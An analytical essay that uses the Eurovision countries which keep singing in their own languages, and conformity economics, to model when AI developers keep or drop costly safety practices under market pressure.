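# Keeping a divergent safety practice under market pressure: what the Eurovision countries that refuse to sing in English suggest about AI developers

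## The question and the two settings

The Eurovision Song Contest is a yearly television competition in which public broadcasters, most of them European, each enter one song for their country. Songs may be in any language, but most are now in English, and those have tended to do better. Nunes Amaral, Capozzi and Helbing (2026), in *Breaking the code*, found four exceptions in France, Italy, Portugal and Spain, which have kept mostly to their own languages. The songs and votes are public, so broadcasters in these countries probably know that English songs tend to do better. The researchers infer that the four countries care more about showing their national culture than about winning.

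Companies that build artificial intelligence present a similar puzzle. Some of them keep, or have promised to keep, safety practices that their rivals do not share and that slow them down, cost them money or lose them customers. Nunes Amaral and colleagues do not discuss such companies. But if they have read the four countries correctly, a competitor can hold on to something it values for decades, even while it sees rivals do better without it. We can then ask whether to expect the same of an AI developer and, separately, whether it ought to do the same.

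### How Eurovision works

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, runs the contest, and its members choose their songs however they like. Italy has typically sent the winner of the Sanremo festival, a domestic competition with a large audience of its own. Other broadcasters use an internal committee. Thirty-five broadcasters entered the 2026 contest in Vienna (EBU, *35 broadcasters to compete at 70th Eurovision Song Contest in Vienna*, 2025).

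Most entrants must qualify for the final through a semi-final. According to the EBU's *Semi-Finals Lineup Confirmed for 70th Eurovision Song Contest* (2026), 30 songs, including Portugal's, competed in two semi-finals of 15, and the top ten from each went on to the final. Austria went directly to the final as host, and so did France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, whose broadcasters are among the contest's largest financial contributors. Spain normally qualifies directly too, but its broadcaster stayed away in 2026 in protest at Israel's participation.

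In the final, each participating country awards two sets of points, one from a jury of music professionals and one from its viewers. The favourite in each set receives 12 points, the runner-up 10, and the next eight songs 8 down to 1. Viewers in the rest of the world together award one more set. The song with the most points wins. Nobody can vote for their own country, so a song in Portuguese depends on votes from jurors and viewers abroad who mostly do not speak the language.

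The winning country gains prestige and, traditionally, stages the next contest. *Eurovision Song Contest changes rules* (Moss, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the organisers added an exception for a winning country that is in an armed conflict or a "sensitive geopolitical situation". Bulgaria won in 2026, and its government has set aside around €20 million towards the 2027 contest in the city of Burgas. The winning broadcaster therefore also takes on the expense of hosting. As host, it is guaranteed a place in the next final, but it has no other head start because every song starts from zero points.

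### The frontier AI market

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In December 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, SpaceX (which bought the developer xAI) and several Chinese companies also compete. The order at the top changes quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an independent testing firm. Others compete on price. Meta charges ten US cents per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) for Muse Ember, its model for repetitive tasks.

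Sales are more concentrated than ability. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to account for most of the frontier market, according to *An update on AI's most important number* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI put every other company that mainly builds models below $1 billion in annual revenue in late 2025. That group excludes Google and Meta, which have much larger businesses elsewhere.

The financial rewards for leading the AI market are far larger than any in a song contest. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). By August its annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion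 pre-IPO* (2026). The latest figure for OpenAI was $40 billion. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because when a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the whole payment and OpenAI books only its own share, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) and Epoch AI both point out.

Revenue on this scale attracts capital. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened 34% above the sale price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. A developer needs the money because training and running models takes enormous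 amounts of computing power. Even with its new revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year. Unlike a Eurovision winner, whose points don't carry over to the next contest, an AI developer can spend the proceeds of one successful model on the next.

Leading also helps a company hire. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. Nolan notes that its prospectus includes an unusual warning that many of them joined for the company's safety mission, and that morale may fall and people may leave if they come to feel the company no longer lives up to those values.

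Influence is harder to measure. When thousands of firms rely on a developer's models, that developer helps set what customers, regulators and rivals regard as normal. Safety-minded developers often give this as their reason for competing at the frontier. But a leading developer also depends on other companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also compete with it for users. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

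AI developers compete on capability, price and reliability. They also adopt safety practices, which are the things they do to find, disclose or reduce the dangers of their models. Four kinds of safety practice matter most for the comparison with Eurovision.

- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company first published in September 2023 and rewrote in February 2026, dropping a central pledge.
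- A risk report concerns a particular model or group of models. In it the developer sets out what its tests found, which dangers remain and why it considers them acceptable.
- In an outside evaluation, the developer lets independent testers examine a model, ideally before release and with freedom to publish what they find.
- A developer can delay a release, or limit it. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work, to approved security customers in November 2026, according to PYMNTS.

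These practices have commercial disadvantages. Testing takes weeks in a market where the lead can change within weeks, competitors may learn something from a detailed report, and an unreleased model earns nothing. Turning customers away also reduces revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. Perfect enforcement would have meant losing that revenue.

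A safety practice is divergent when a developer keeps it although the market leaders do not share it. The label depends on what other companies do, so it can change while the practice stays the same. If all the leaders began to publish risk reports next month, a developer that had published them for years would no longer diverge. A market leader can also diverge from the other leaders.

A developer could instead copy the leaders. Copying is easy to see in Eurovision, where broadcasters look at which songs did well and send something similar. Over time, the imitators lose the advantage they were after. "What was once a competitive edge is now the standard," Capozzi remarks in the Complexity Science Hub's *Why the Eurovision Song Contest Never Fails to Entertain* (2026). Nunes Amaral and colleagues call the pull towards what the others do "peer pressure". This pressure comes from the others'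 example, since broadcasters aren't fined for sending a song in Portuguese.

AI developers can see less of one another's work than Eurovision countries can. They know their rivals' prices, release dates and test scores, but much of how a rival trained its model stays secret. A developer that copies the leaders therefore copies what it can see. It releases models as often as they do, charges no more, serves the same customers and discloses no more. Safety practices can also spread or disappear through this copying. People call competition a race to the bottom when it leads rivals to weaken their safety practices, and a race to the top when it leads rivals to strengthen them.

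### The argument

The inference from the four countries to an AI developer depends on four premises. In these premises, "entrant" means any competitor, whether a broadcaster or a company.

1. There is a proven lesson about success. Past results show that some practice raises the chance of winning. In Eurovision the practice is singing in English. The usual candidate in AI is speed: release more capable models sooner, and do not let testing or disclosure hold them up.

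2. The entrant knows the lesson and values another attribute more. The valued attribute might be a language, openness or a safety commitment. Knowledge matters here because only an entrant that knows the lesson can refuse it. A broadcaster that had never noticed the advantage of English would switch on noticing it, and a company that was slow only for lack of money would speed up on getting some. Deliberate non-conformity is the case in which neither information nor money is missing.

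3. The entrant can bear the cost and stay in the competition. The cost of divergence is the success it gives up by keeping the attribute: points for a broadcaster, and for a developer some mixture of revenue, capital, staff and influence. However much an entrant cares about an attribute, it cannot go on displaying it in a competition it has had to leave.

4. What the entrant values is achieved whether or not others do the same. A song in Portuguese puts Portuguese on the stage even if every other song that evening is in English. To apply the premise to a developer, one has to know what the developer wants from its practice. It may want to be honest about its own models, or it may want no company to release a dangerous one.

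From these it follows that one can expect the entrant to persist, that is, to keep the valued attribute although its rivals do not.

Suppose all four premises hold and another song in English wins. The Portuguese broadcaster has learned nothing new. It can still bear the disadvantage of not singing in English, and it still gets what it wants in return. Neither this result nor next year's gives it a reason to change. The conclusion is a forecast, however, and holds only as long as the premises do. The lesson may go out of date, the disadvantage may grow too large for the entrant to bear, or the entrant may come to want something else.

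This last possibility raises the question of who "the entrant" is. Broadcasters and companies are made up of people who may want different things. "Italy values its language more than winning" is shorthand for a pattern in the decisions of festival juries, producers and executives, and other people in those roles could decide differently. The same is true of a developer, although only a few people may matter there. According to Nolan, Anthropic's seven cofounders hold most of the power in the company through a special class structure for its shares, so forecasting what Anthropic will value largely means forecasting what those seven people will value.

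A developer that doubts whether its safety practice achieves much on its own can make a conditional commitment instead of simply keeping or dropping the practice. Such a promise binds the developer only if its rivals act in a stated way. A broadcaster could similarly promise to sing in its own language only if its neighbours sang in theirs, but this would look odd, because a broadcaster that wants its language on the stage can put it there without them.

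### Predicting and recommending

Expecting an entrant to persist does not mean advising it to. The four premises describe what wins, what the entrant knows and wants, what losses it can bear, and how far its success in getting what it wants depends on others. A reader can accept them all without approving of what the entrant wants. The same argument would apply if the practice were secrecy instead of openness. Suppose a rich developer refuses to disclose anything about its models, although customers would pay more for a company that did. One should expect the secrecy to last, but it does not follow that the company is right to keep it.

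Nunes Amaral and colleagues explain the results of past contests rather than give advice. They describe the behaviour of the four countries as consistent with "utility functions", rankings of outcomes by how much an entrant wants them, in which featuring national culture ranks above winning. They also call it rational for a country to give something up to promote its language. "Rational" here means that the choice fits the country's aims, whether or not those aims are good. The Complexity Science Hub article comes closer to advice when it says that businesses sometimes have to depart from established strategies to solve a problem. But that advice is about how to succeed, so it doesn't support a company that departs from the established strategy knowing that it will do worse.

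A recommendation needs further premises, which are harder to establish. One would have to show that the benefits of the valued attribute outweigh its disadvantages, counting everyone the choice affects. If a broadcaster misjudges this, the country finishes lower than it might have and some viewers are disappointed. But a developer's safety practice affects people who never bought its products and have no say in the decision. One would also have to compare persistence with the alternatives, including the awkward one in which the developer gives up the practice, stays at the front of the field and uses its influence there to argue for rules that bind everyone.

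A developer may also have excellent reasons to keep a practice that no sensible observer expects it to keep, for example because its investors would replace the management first. That forecast doesn't weaken the recommendation to keep the practice, but it is a reason to look for ways to make the practice easier to keep.

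## The four Eurovision countries that kept their own languages

The evidence that Eurovision offers a proven lesson, and that some entrants know it and decline to follow it, comes mainly from one study. Nunes Amaral and colleagues gathered 1,763 songs from 51 countries, from the contests of 1956 to 2024. They took the languages and points from Wikipedia, the words from a lyrics site and audio measurements from Spotify. They then looked for signs that broadcasters had changed their songs in response to past results.

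Over the decades, Eurovision songs became more danceable, wordier and closer to mainstream pop. The most abrupt change was the move to English, but France, Italy, Portugal and Spain largely kept singing in their own languages.

### The language rules

In the contest's first decade, broadcasters could choose any language, and by custom they chose their own. *Do songs in English do better?* (Palacios-Hidalgo and Huertas-Abril, 2025) traces the first language rule to 1965, when Sweden sang in English. From 1966, the EBU required each country to sing in one of its national languages. It suspended this rule from 1973 to 1976, restored it in 1977 and dropped it for good from 1999.

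Under the rule, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Malta could sing in English because it is an official language in all three. Other broadcasters could include some English at most, but Nunes Amaral and colleagues note that a few bent the rule by entering songs with most of their verses in English.

English spread each time the EBU lifted the rule, modestly in the 1970s and suddenly in 1999. After 1999, around 80% of songs were wholly or partly in English, though a caption in the same study gives "over 70%". French and German, both common in the early contests, had been declining for decades.

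English had taken over earlier among the most successful songs. Its five-year average share of winners was 40% to 60% by the 1970s and nearly 80% by the early 1990s. French was the leading language among the top songs before 1970 but almost vanished from the top five after 1990. The researchers conclude that broadcasters learned the advantage of English while most still couldn't use it, and switched together once the EBU let them.

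### Did countries learn from the winners?

A country might take up English for reasons that have nothing to do with past results. Its singers may want careers abroad, for example. To look for learning, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each country, which is a standard way of relating a yes-or-no outcome to a quantity that varies. The outcome was whether the country's song in a given year had any English in it. The quantity, x, was the share of recent successful songs with English in them. The model gives the probability of English as

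p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bx)))

and the researchers look for the values of a and b that best fit the country's history. If b is positive, the country becomes likelier to use English as more of the successful songs do. With invented values of a = −4 and b = 8, the probability is 12% when a quarter of the successful songs use English, and 88% when three quarters do.

The researchers tried several definitions of "successful", including the winner alone, the top three, the top five and all the songs, over periods of different lengths. The top three of the previous five years gave the best predictions, and with that measure the relationship was statistically significant for 10 countries. In an early version of the paper, a preprint released in May 2025, Nunes Amaral and colleagues had instead chosen the top five of the previous three years, which worked for 10 of 18 countries. Picking the best of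 many predictors makes the fit look better than it is. The change between versions also suggests that the data do not identify a single pattern of imitation.

The history of the rules creates a more serious problem. Before 1999 most countries could not enter a song in English, whatever they had learned, while English was becoming more common among the top songs. A country that switched in 1999 would therefore use English rarely when few top songs were in English and often once many were, even if nobody at its broadcaster had ever looked at the results. The model, as the researchers describe it, does not include the rule. It shows that English rose in these countries along with its use in successful songs, but not that the countries copied those songs.

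A poor fit to the model does not necessarily mean that a country refused to switch to English. The preprint lists eight countries for which the model did not work, including France, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Of the other four, Israel mixed its languages, Luxembourg stopped competing after 1993, and Cyprus and Denmark switched to English too abruptly. The model has trouble with a sudden switch because making the curve steeper always improves the fit. Denmark took up English decisively, but it is missing from the list of countries that learned to use English, as France is. The evidence that four countries kept their own languages comes from a simpler comparison of the languages each country used before and after 1999.

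Danceability, which Spotify scores from features such as tempo, steadiness of rhythm and strength of beat, spread differently. Most songs had an acoustic sound before 1980, and after that songs from every country scored high on danceability. For danceability, the researchers used a linear regression, which relates one quantity to another by a straight line, and found a significant relationship for eight countries. The best predictor was the danceability of the top five songs over the previous five years. In the preprint, the best predictor was the danceability of all the other countries' songs over the previous three years. Following the top five would mean copying success, while following everyone might only mean keeping up with fashion, which was also changing outside the contest.

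France, Italy, Portugal and Spain took up danceable, wordier pop along with everyone else, but kept their own languages. They were evidently following what happened in the contest, which makes it harder to believe that they had simply failed to notice other countries singing in English.

### How much English helps

Nunes Amaral and colleagues say that English "dramatically" increased a song's competitiveness, but they do not estimate how much it raises a song's chances. A count of the winners shows why that would be difficult to estimate. The table counts a song as English if all or almost all of it is in English.

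| Contests | Language rule | Winning songs | In English | English winners from the UK or Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1965 | Free choice | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1966–1972 | National languages | 10 (four tied in 1969) | 3 | 3 |
| 1973–1976 | Free choice | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977–1998 | National languages | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| 1999–2026 | Free choice | 27 | 21 | 0 |

While the rule was in force, every winner in English came from the United Kingdom or Ireland. The high share of English winners in the early 1990s is largely due to Ireland, which won four of the five contests from 1992 to 1996. A Danish broadcaster could conclude from these results either that singing in English helped countries win or that Ireland sent good songs.

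Robertson (2026), in *The Death of the English Monopoly*, considers it simplistic to credit English alone for British and Irish success, but notes that both countries did dramatically worse once everyone could sing in English. Neither has won since, as one would expect if English had been their advantage and their rivals then gained it. However, viewers began voting by telephone at around the same time, and many new countries joined soon afterwards, so the timing does not prove that the language change caused the decline.

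Contests with a free choice of language are better evidence of whether English helps, because non-English-speaking countries could try English in those years. Sweden won with it in 1974, through ABBA's "Waterloo", and the Netherlands won with it in 1975. Since 1999, 21 of the 27 winners have sung in English and two more, both Ukrainian, mixed English with another language, so 23 winners had a substantial amount of English. But if 80% of all entries had some English in them, about 22 of the 27 winners would have had some even if voters were indifferent to language. The winners since 1999 are therefore weak evidence that English helps.

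The top three places give a stronger hint. By Robertson's count, only two songs in languages other than English finished in the top three in the nine contests after Serbia's 2007 win, from 2008 to 2016. Songs without English would have taken about five of those 27 places if they had done as well as the rest.

Four songs with no English have won since 1999:

- Serbia's "Molitva" in 2007, in Serbian
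- Portugal's "Amar pelos dois" in 2017, in Portuguese
- Italy's "Zitti e buoni" in 2021, in Italian
- Ukraine's "Stefania" in 2022, in Ukrainian

Ukraine won less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion, and many viewers probably voted out of sympathy. The other three wins have no such obvious explanation. Portugal's 758 points are still the record. In 2021 none of the top three songs was in English. Nunes Amaral and colleagues describe two of the four winning countries as giving up a competitive advantage.

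In an independent study in the journal *Diacrítica*, Palacios-Hidalgo and Huertas-Abril examined 1,721 songs from the same period, leaving out the cancelled 2020 contest. They conclude that songs in English do better, but their totals do not show it. Songs with some English made up 48.5% of all entries but only about 45% of top-five songs. They had predicted that most top-five songs would use English, and they treat this as confirmed, although English was only the most common single language and 195 of the 357 songs did not use it.

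Their totals don't show that English is a disadvantage either, because they combine very different eras. The early contests had few entrants and few songs in English. A French song in the 1960s competed with about 15 others for the top five places, while an English song today competes with well over 30. Contests before 1999 supply more than 60% of the top-five places in the data but fewer than half of the songs. This lowers the overall English share of the top five, and would do so even if English songs had done slightly better than the others every year.

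Palacios-Hidalgo and Huertas-Abril attribute the advantage mainly to viewers across Europe understanding English lyrics more easily. This is plausible, but they did not measure what viewers understood. They also observe that English often goes with the polished contemporary pop that juries and viewers like. If so, some of the advantage comes from the production. Neither study compares similar songs from the same country in different languages, which would be a better test. English probably helped for much of the period after 1999, especially up to 2016, but nobody has measured how much, so nobody knows how much France, Italy, Portugal and Spain gave up.

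### The Red Queen effect

Nunes Amaral and colleagues use the term "Red Queen" effect for the loss of an advantage as competitors copy it. The name comes from a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place, and biologists use it for species that must keep evolving to keep up with their competitors. When three of 20 songs are in English, an English song has an edge over 17 rivals, but when 30 of 38 are, it has an edge over only eight. The researchers argue that English then becomes a minimum requirement, because a song needs it to avoid failure but won't win just by having it.

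They think language and danceability evolved in different ways. English became a fixed standard that nearly everyone met. The standard for danceability kept moving, because the top songs departed from the average and other countries then imitated them. This imitation can make a whole field sound alike. A commentator for Oxford University Press (2026) could make a case for at least half of the 25 finalists in Vienna, and suspected that songwriters "may have learned their lessons too well".

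Portugal and Italy won without singing in English, so "minimum requirement" is too strong a description of it. Copying among the other countries may even have helped them, because once almost every song was in English, a song in Portuguese was unusual and perhaps easier for viewers to remember. A broadcaster that believes English is a minimum requirement should use it, while one that believes rarity helps should avoid it. The study does not show which belief is right.

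Broadcasters have since partly returned to their own languages. In 2016 only three of 42 songs had no English, according to Robertson. The Week's *The rise of non-English songs at Eurovision* reports that more than 80% of songs were entirely in English in the three years after 2014. By Robertson's count, that share fell every year from 2021, reaching 13 of 37 songs in 2025. Even Sweden and Germany, which Nunes Amaral and colleagues say have "fully optimized" their songs for the international market, sang mainly in their own languages that year, but both returned to English in 2026.

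In *Eurovision 2026*, Ross (2026) counts 16 songs entirely in English that year, 12 with no English and seven that mixed English with other languages. English-only songs rose from 35% of the field in 2025 to 46%, but remained far below their peak. The researchers' statement that the rise of English "shows no sign of reversing" no longer holds, and neither does Capozzi's remark to the Complexity Science Hub in April 2026 that almost all the songs are now in English.

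The results have not followed the same pattern as the entries. Austria won in 2025 with a song in English, and Israel and Estonia came second and third, according to EBU's *Austria’s JJ wins 69th Eurovision Song Contest with ‘Wasted Love’* (2025). Both songs were partly in English. Sweden, the heavy favourite, sang in Swedish and finished fourth. In 2026 Bulgaria won in English with 516 points. ESCToday (2026) reports that the juries placed Denmark, singing in Danish, joint second, with France close behind.

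Songs in English have won the last four contests, though fewer broadcasters now use the language than in the 2010s. Before the 2026 contest, Robertson wondered whether English was becoming distinctive again, as the one language in the contest that most viewers understand. Four winners are too few to tell, but if he is right, the value of singing in English depends on how many other countries do it, and broadcasters would need to reassess their choice as that number changes.

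### France, Italy, Portugal and Spain

To explain why these countries would put their culture above winning, Nunes Amaral and colleagues point out that French, Portuguese and Spanish have many speakers worldwide. They leave Italian out of this explanation and offer no other for Italy.

The researchers inferred the preference from behaviour, without interviewing broadcasters or examining their records, so both the preference and the knowledge that English helps are assumptions that fit the songs. Other motives, such as pleasing a domestic audience or trying to stand out, could produce the same songs. CORDIS's *Twelve points go to… data?*, a summary from the European Commission's research information service, includes two explanations within a few lines: that the four countries value identity above victory, and that they use identity strategically to distinguish themselves. If they sing in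 their own languages because they think it will help them win, they are not giving up anything.

The researchers strengthen their case by comparing the four with Germany. Germany switched to English as other countries did, although it has a larger population than any of the four, the largest economy in Europe and a widely spoken language. It won in German in 1982 and in English in 2010. This is evidence against the idea that any large country can ignore what other countries do. It also suggests that an automatic place in the final is not the whole explanation, since Germany has one and Portugal does not. But Germany is only one country, and German is a major language too, so the researchers need to show that the number of speakers worldwide explains why Germany behaved so differently from Italy.

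In the preprint, the researchers wrote that the four countries value featuring their "national language" more than winning. In the published study, they changed this to "national culture". The earlier wording fits the evidence better, because these countries kept their languages but, by the researchers' own measurements, adopted the same danceable pop as everyone else. A broadcaster determined to show its national culture might also have kept more of its musical traditions.

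The researchers also changed their description of what the countries were resisting. In the preprint it was "'peer' pressure", and Ireland was listed among the countries that shunned it, which is odd because Ireland has nearly always sung in English. In the published abstract it is "Anglo-Saxon cultural influence", and the researchers suggest that the resistance may extend beyond culture. The body of the published paper still refers to "peer pressure" but no longer lists Ireland among the countries resisting it. The researchers also cut the preprint's claim that their observations "appear to be valid beyond Eurovision". Any competitor, including a company, can feel pressure from its peers, but resistance to Anglo-Saxon influence is a narrower trait. If that trait is what distinguishes France and Spain, their example tells us less about competitors in general.

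According to EuroMix (2025), a fan news site, France's five wins, Italy's three and Spain's two were all in the national language. Nine of those ten wins came before 1999, when custom or the rules favoured national languages, so they are weak evidence of commitment. All four countries have made exceptions since then. France's 2008 song was largely in English, and a member of the French parliament lodged a complaint about it. In 2016, the low point for languages other than English, Spain sent its first song entirely in English, and France and Italy both mixed English into theirs (Open University, 2016). Portugal did not compete that year. It had never sung in English until then, but it has since entered a song with no Portuguese in it.

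When English was most dominant, three of the four countries took part, and all three used some English in their songs. They then went back to their own languages, and two of the four won within five years of each other. The four have strong habits of singing in their own languages, with some lapses, and have kept to them much more than most other countries have since 1999.

In 2026 France, Italy and Portugal again sang without English, as did nine other countries, so the practice was no longer especially divergent. One of the nine was Denmark, which had earlier switched to English so completely that the regression could not model it. The Week reports an intense public debate in Denmark about whether to translate the song into English. The broadcaster's Eurovision producer, Erik Struve Hansen, said he was "extremely proud" that the singer would perform it in Danish, as he had written it. Denmark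 is therefore a documented case of a country considering English and rejecting it, which the study does not provide for any of the four.

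## When ignoring a proven lesson is rational

In 2026 Danes argued over whether their song should be in English, and it went to Vienna in Danish. Economists would call a choice like this rational if the people making it value the language more than the chance of winning they give up. That comparison can be written in one line of algebra, but it is harder to tell whether a real broadcaster or company is making it, because entrants have several reasons to follow their rivals and several others not to.

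### Following and not following

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two kinds of conformity. Under informational influence, people take what others say or do "as evidence about reality", because the others may know better. Under normative influence, people do what others expect of them to win approval or avoid ridicule.

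Their experiment used 101 students at New York University. Each student had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, an easy task, while three supposed fellow students gave their answers aloud. The three were working for the experimenters, and in 24 of 36 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the real student joined them in 7.1 of their errors. When students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, the average was 5.9. Deutsch and Gerard then had groups compete for theatre tickets, which would go to those with the fewest errors. Students in the competing groups, still behind partitions, made 12.5 errors on average, although every error hurt their group's chances of winning.

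Students answering face to face made fewer errors when they wrote down an answer first. Errors fell to 1.7 among those who wrote on a sheet they would later throw away, and to 2.5 among those who signed the sheet and handed it in. A published safety framework may work in a similar way, since a developer that has put its policy in writing must contradict itself to follow its rivals. But the students gained little by agreeing with the others, so the experiment is poor evidence of how long a written commitment would last against a large financial reward.

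In these terms, the "peer pressure" that Nunes Amaral and colleagues describe is mainly informational. Other broadcasters' results suggest that English helps, but those broadcasters don't mind if Portugal sings in Portuguese. An AI developer faces both kinds of influence. Its rivals' sales are information about what customers want, while its investors expect it to keep up. The difference affects how long conformity lasts. According to OpenTextBC's psychology textbook (*Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*), informational influence normally changes what people privately believe. Deutsch and Gerard note that people can also go along with a group while disbelieving it. A developer that shortened its testing only to satisfy investors might lengthen it again under more patient ones, but a developer that had come to think the testing useless would not.

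An entrant that doesn't follow the others may know the lesson but put something else first, which is the independence that deliberate non-conformity requires. It may instead be anti-conformist and want to be different whatever the others do. Or it may not know the lesson, or be unable to apply it. Entrants of these four kinds can look the same from outside for years, but different events would lead each to change.

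| Why the entrant does not follow | What would change its behaviour |
|---|---|
| Independence | A higher cost of divergence, or a change in what it values |
| Anti-conformity | Other entrants taking up the same attribute |
| Ignorance | Learning about past results |
| Inability | Getting the money, skill or permission it lacked |

Anti-conformists' choices depend on other people's as much as conformists' choices do. In *Chunky Shoes*, Fearon (1998) models people who choose among styles of shoe and vary in how much they want to stand out or blend in. Those who want to stand out prefer styles that few others wear, so they have a reason to give up a style once it becomes popular. Someone who wears a style only because it is comfortable has no such reason.

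### Strong preferences and conformity

Among people who all feel the same pressure, some conform and others don't. Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, explains this with a model in which each person has a preferred action and loses something by doing anything else, but also wants status. Status depends on what others believe about the person's preferences. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, people infer them from actions.

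Suppose that people with moderate preferences have the most status. Someone with slightly unusual preferences can pass for a moderate, while sacrificing little, by doing exactly what moderates do. Once many people do this, others take even a small departure from the standard as a sign of extreme preferences. A large group with varied preferences therefore settles on a single action, which economists call pooling. People with strong enough preferences stay out of the pool because they dislike conforming more than they value the status. They tend to depart widely from the standard, since a small departure would lose them the status and bring them only slightly closer to what they prefer.

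A simplified version of Bernheim's model, with invented numbers, shows who conforms. Suppose conforming brings status worth 9, and a person who conforms loses the square of the distance between their preferred action and the standard. Someone at a distance of 2 would lose 4 and so conforms, while someone at a distance of 4 would lose 16 and so refuses. If the status were worth 25, both would conform. In the full model, too, nobody conforms when status matters little, and everyone does when it matters enough.

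The model fits Eurovision only loosely, because a broadcaster that enters a song in Portuguese risks losing points more than the respect of other broadcasters. It may describe AI developers better. Investors who see a company release an AI model late often can't tell whether the company is careful or behind, so a developer that mildly prefers longer testing has a reason to keep to its rivals' schedule, and only one that cares a great deal about testing will be visibly late.

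A visible and costly safety practice may not be good evidence of strong preferences, because status can also come from seeming to care. *A Theory of Hypocrisy* extends Bernheim's framework to cases in which the least esteemed people pretend to be the most esteemed. Where customers and officials admire caution, a developer with little interest in it may adopt the practices that outsiders notice most.

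Bernheim's model also takes preferences as given. In *Understanding Conformity*, Bernheim and Exley contrast such explanations with ones in which social influence changes what people want. If explanations of the second kind are right, a developer surrounded by less cautious companies may gradually care less about caution, without ever deciding that its disadvantages are too great. The model below leaves this possibility out.

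### A simple model

Suppose an entrant values winning at V and its attribute at w. Its chance of winning is p if it follows the proven lesson and q if it keeps the attribute instead. Following the lesson is worth pV on average. Keeping the attribute is worth qV + w, because the entrant enjoys the attribute whether it wins or loses. It does better by keeping the attribute if

w > V(p − q)

Suppose winning is worth 100 to a broadcaster, and a song in English has a 5% chance of winning, against 3% for a song in the national language. (In a field of 35, the average chance is just under 3%.) English is then worth 5 on average. The national language is worth 3 plus w, where w is the value the broadcaster places on using it, apart from any chance of winning. The broadcaster should keep the national language if w exceeds 2.

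A broadcaster that cares 50 times as much about winning as about its language is therefore on the borderline. A country that gives up two percentage points of its chance of winning shows only that it values its culture more than a fiftieth as much as winning. This is weaker than what Nunes Amaral and colleagues infer in the Eurovision study, that the four countries value their national culture more than winning. To show that, a country would have to give up a near-certain victory.

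The result also depends on the size of p − q, which nobody has measured for Eurovision. If songs in languages other than English have become rare enough to be memorable, q may be as large as p, or larger. Even an entrant with no attachment to its language would then keep it, since it would give up nothing by doing so.

The threshold rises in proportion to the prize. With the same chances, w must exceed 20 if winning is worth 1,000, and 200 if it is worth 10,000. Consider a developer that values a safety practice at 5 and loses two percentage points by keeping it. It keeps the practice while the prize is worth less than 250 and drops it once the prize is worth more, even though it cares about safety as much as before. Someone who knew only its early record would wrongly forecast that it would keep the practice. As the revenues of frontier developers grow, a practice that survived when the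 market was small has to meet a much higher threshold.

However, w may grow as well, because a safety practice does more good when the models it covers could do more harm. Eurovision differs here, since a larger audience does not make a lyric more Portuguese. If the danger grows as fast as the prize, the developer's decision does not change. Which grows faster is an empirical question and may differ between practices. Testing for dangerous capabilities probably becomes more valuable as models improve, while reporting how a company collected its training data may not.

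### When the attribute matters only to a winner

So far the entrant has enjoyed its attribute simply by taking part. Now suppose that the attribute is worth w only if the entrant wins. Following the lesson is still worth pV. Keeping the attribute is now worth q(V + w), because an entrant that loses gets nothing from it. The condition becomes

w > V(p/q − 1)

With the same numbers, w must now exceed 100 × (5/3 − 1), or about 67, instead of 2. The entrant's chances and the prize haven't changed, but the entrant now gets the benefit of the attribute only 3% of the time, so the benefit has to be about 33 times as large.

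Portugal's broadcaster is close to the first case, because its song is still performed in Portuguese even if it comes last. A developer that wants only to be honest about its own models, or to avoid causing harm itself, is in a similar position, whatever its market share.

A developer that wants to lower the world's risk from AI may be closer to the second case. If it loses its customers and standing by being careful, less careful companies will build the most capable models, and its caution will have done little to reduce the total danger. To lower that risk, it may need enough influence to change what other companies do or what governments require of them.

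Many developers probably want both. Let a be what the practice is worth just for taking part, and b what it is worth in addition if the developer wins. The developer keeps the practice if

a + qb > V(p − q)

Suppose a is 1 and b is 30. The left side is then 1 + 0.03 × 30 = 1.9, just under 2. This developer values its practice at 31 in total but still does better by dropping it. If all 31 had come from taking part, it would easily have kept the practice. Forecasting what a developer will do therefore requires knowing what it hopes to achieve by being careful, as well as how much it cares.

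The second version exaggerates the problem in some ways. Eurovision has one winner, but the second or third most successful AI developer still has customers and revenue, and governments still listen to it. The gap between the two thresholds is also smaller for an entrant with good prospects. If p is 50% and q is 30%, w must exceed 20 in the first version and 67 in the second, so the problem is smaller for a market leader that cares about the outcome than for an outsider with the same values. A losing company can also still achieve something if its rivals copy its tests or its research.

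In another way, the model overstates the case for keeping the practice. It assumes that a developer that follows the lesson and wins achieves none of its safety aims. But such a developer may believe it would use a leading position better than its rivals would, which is part of Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier. Whether or not that belief is true, it makes following the lesson even more attractive.

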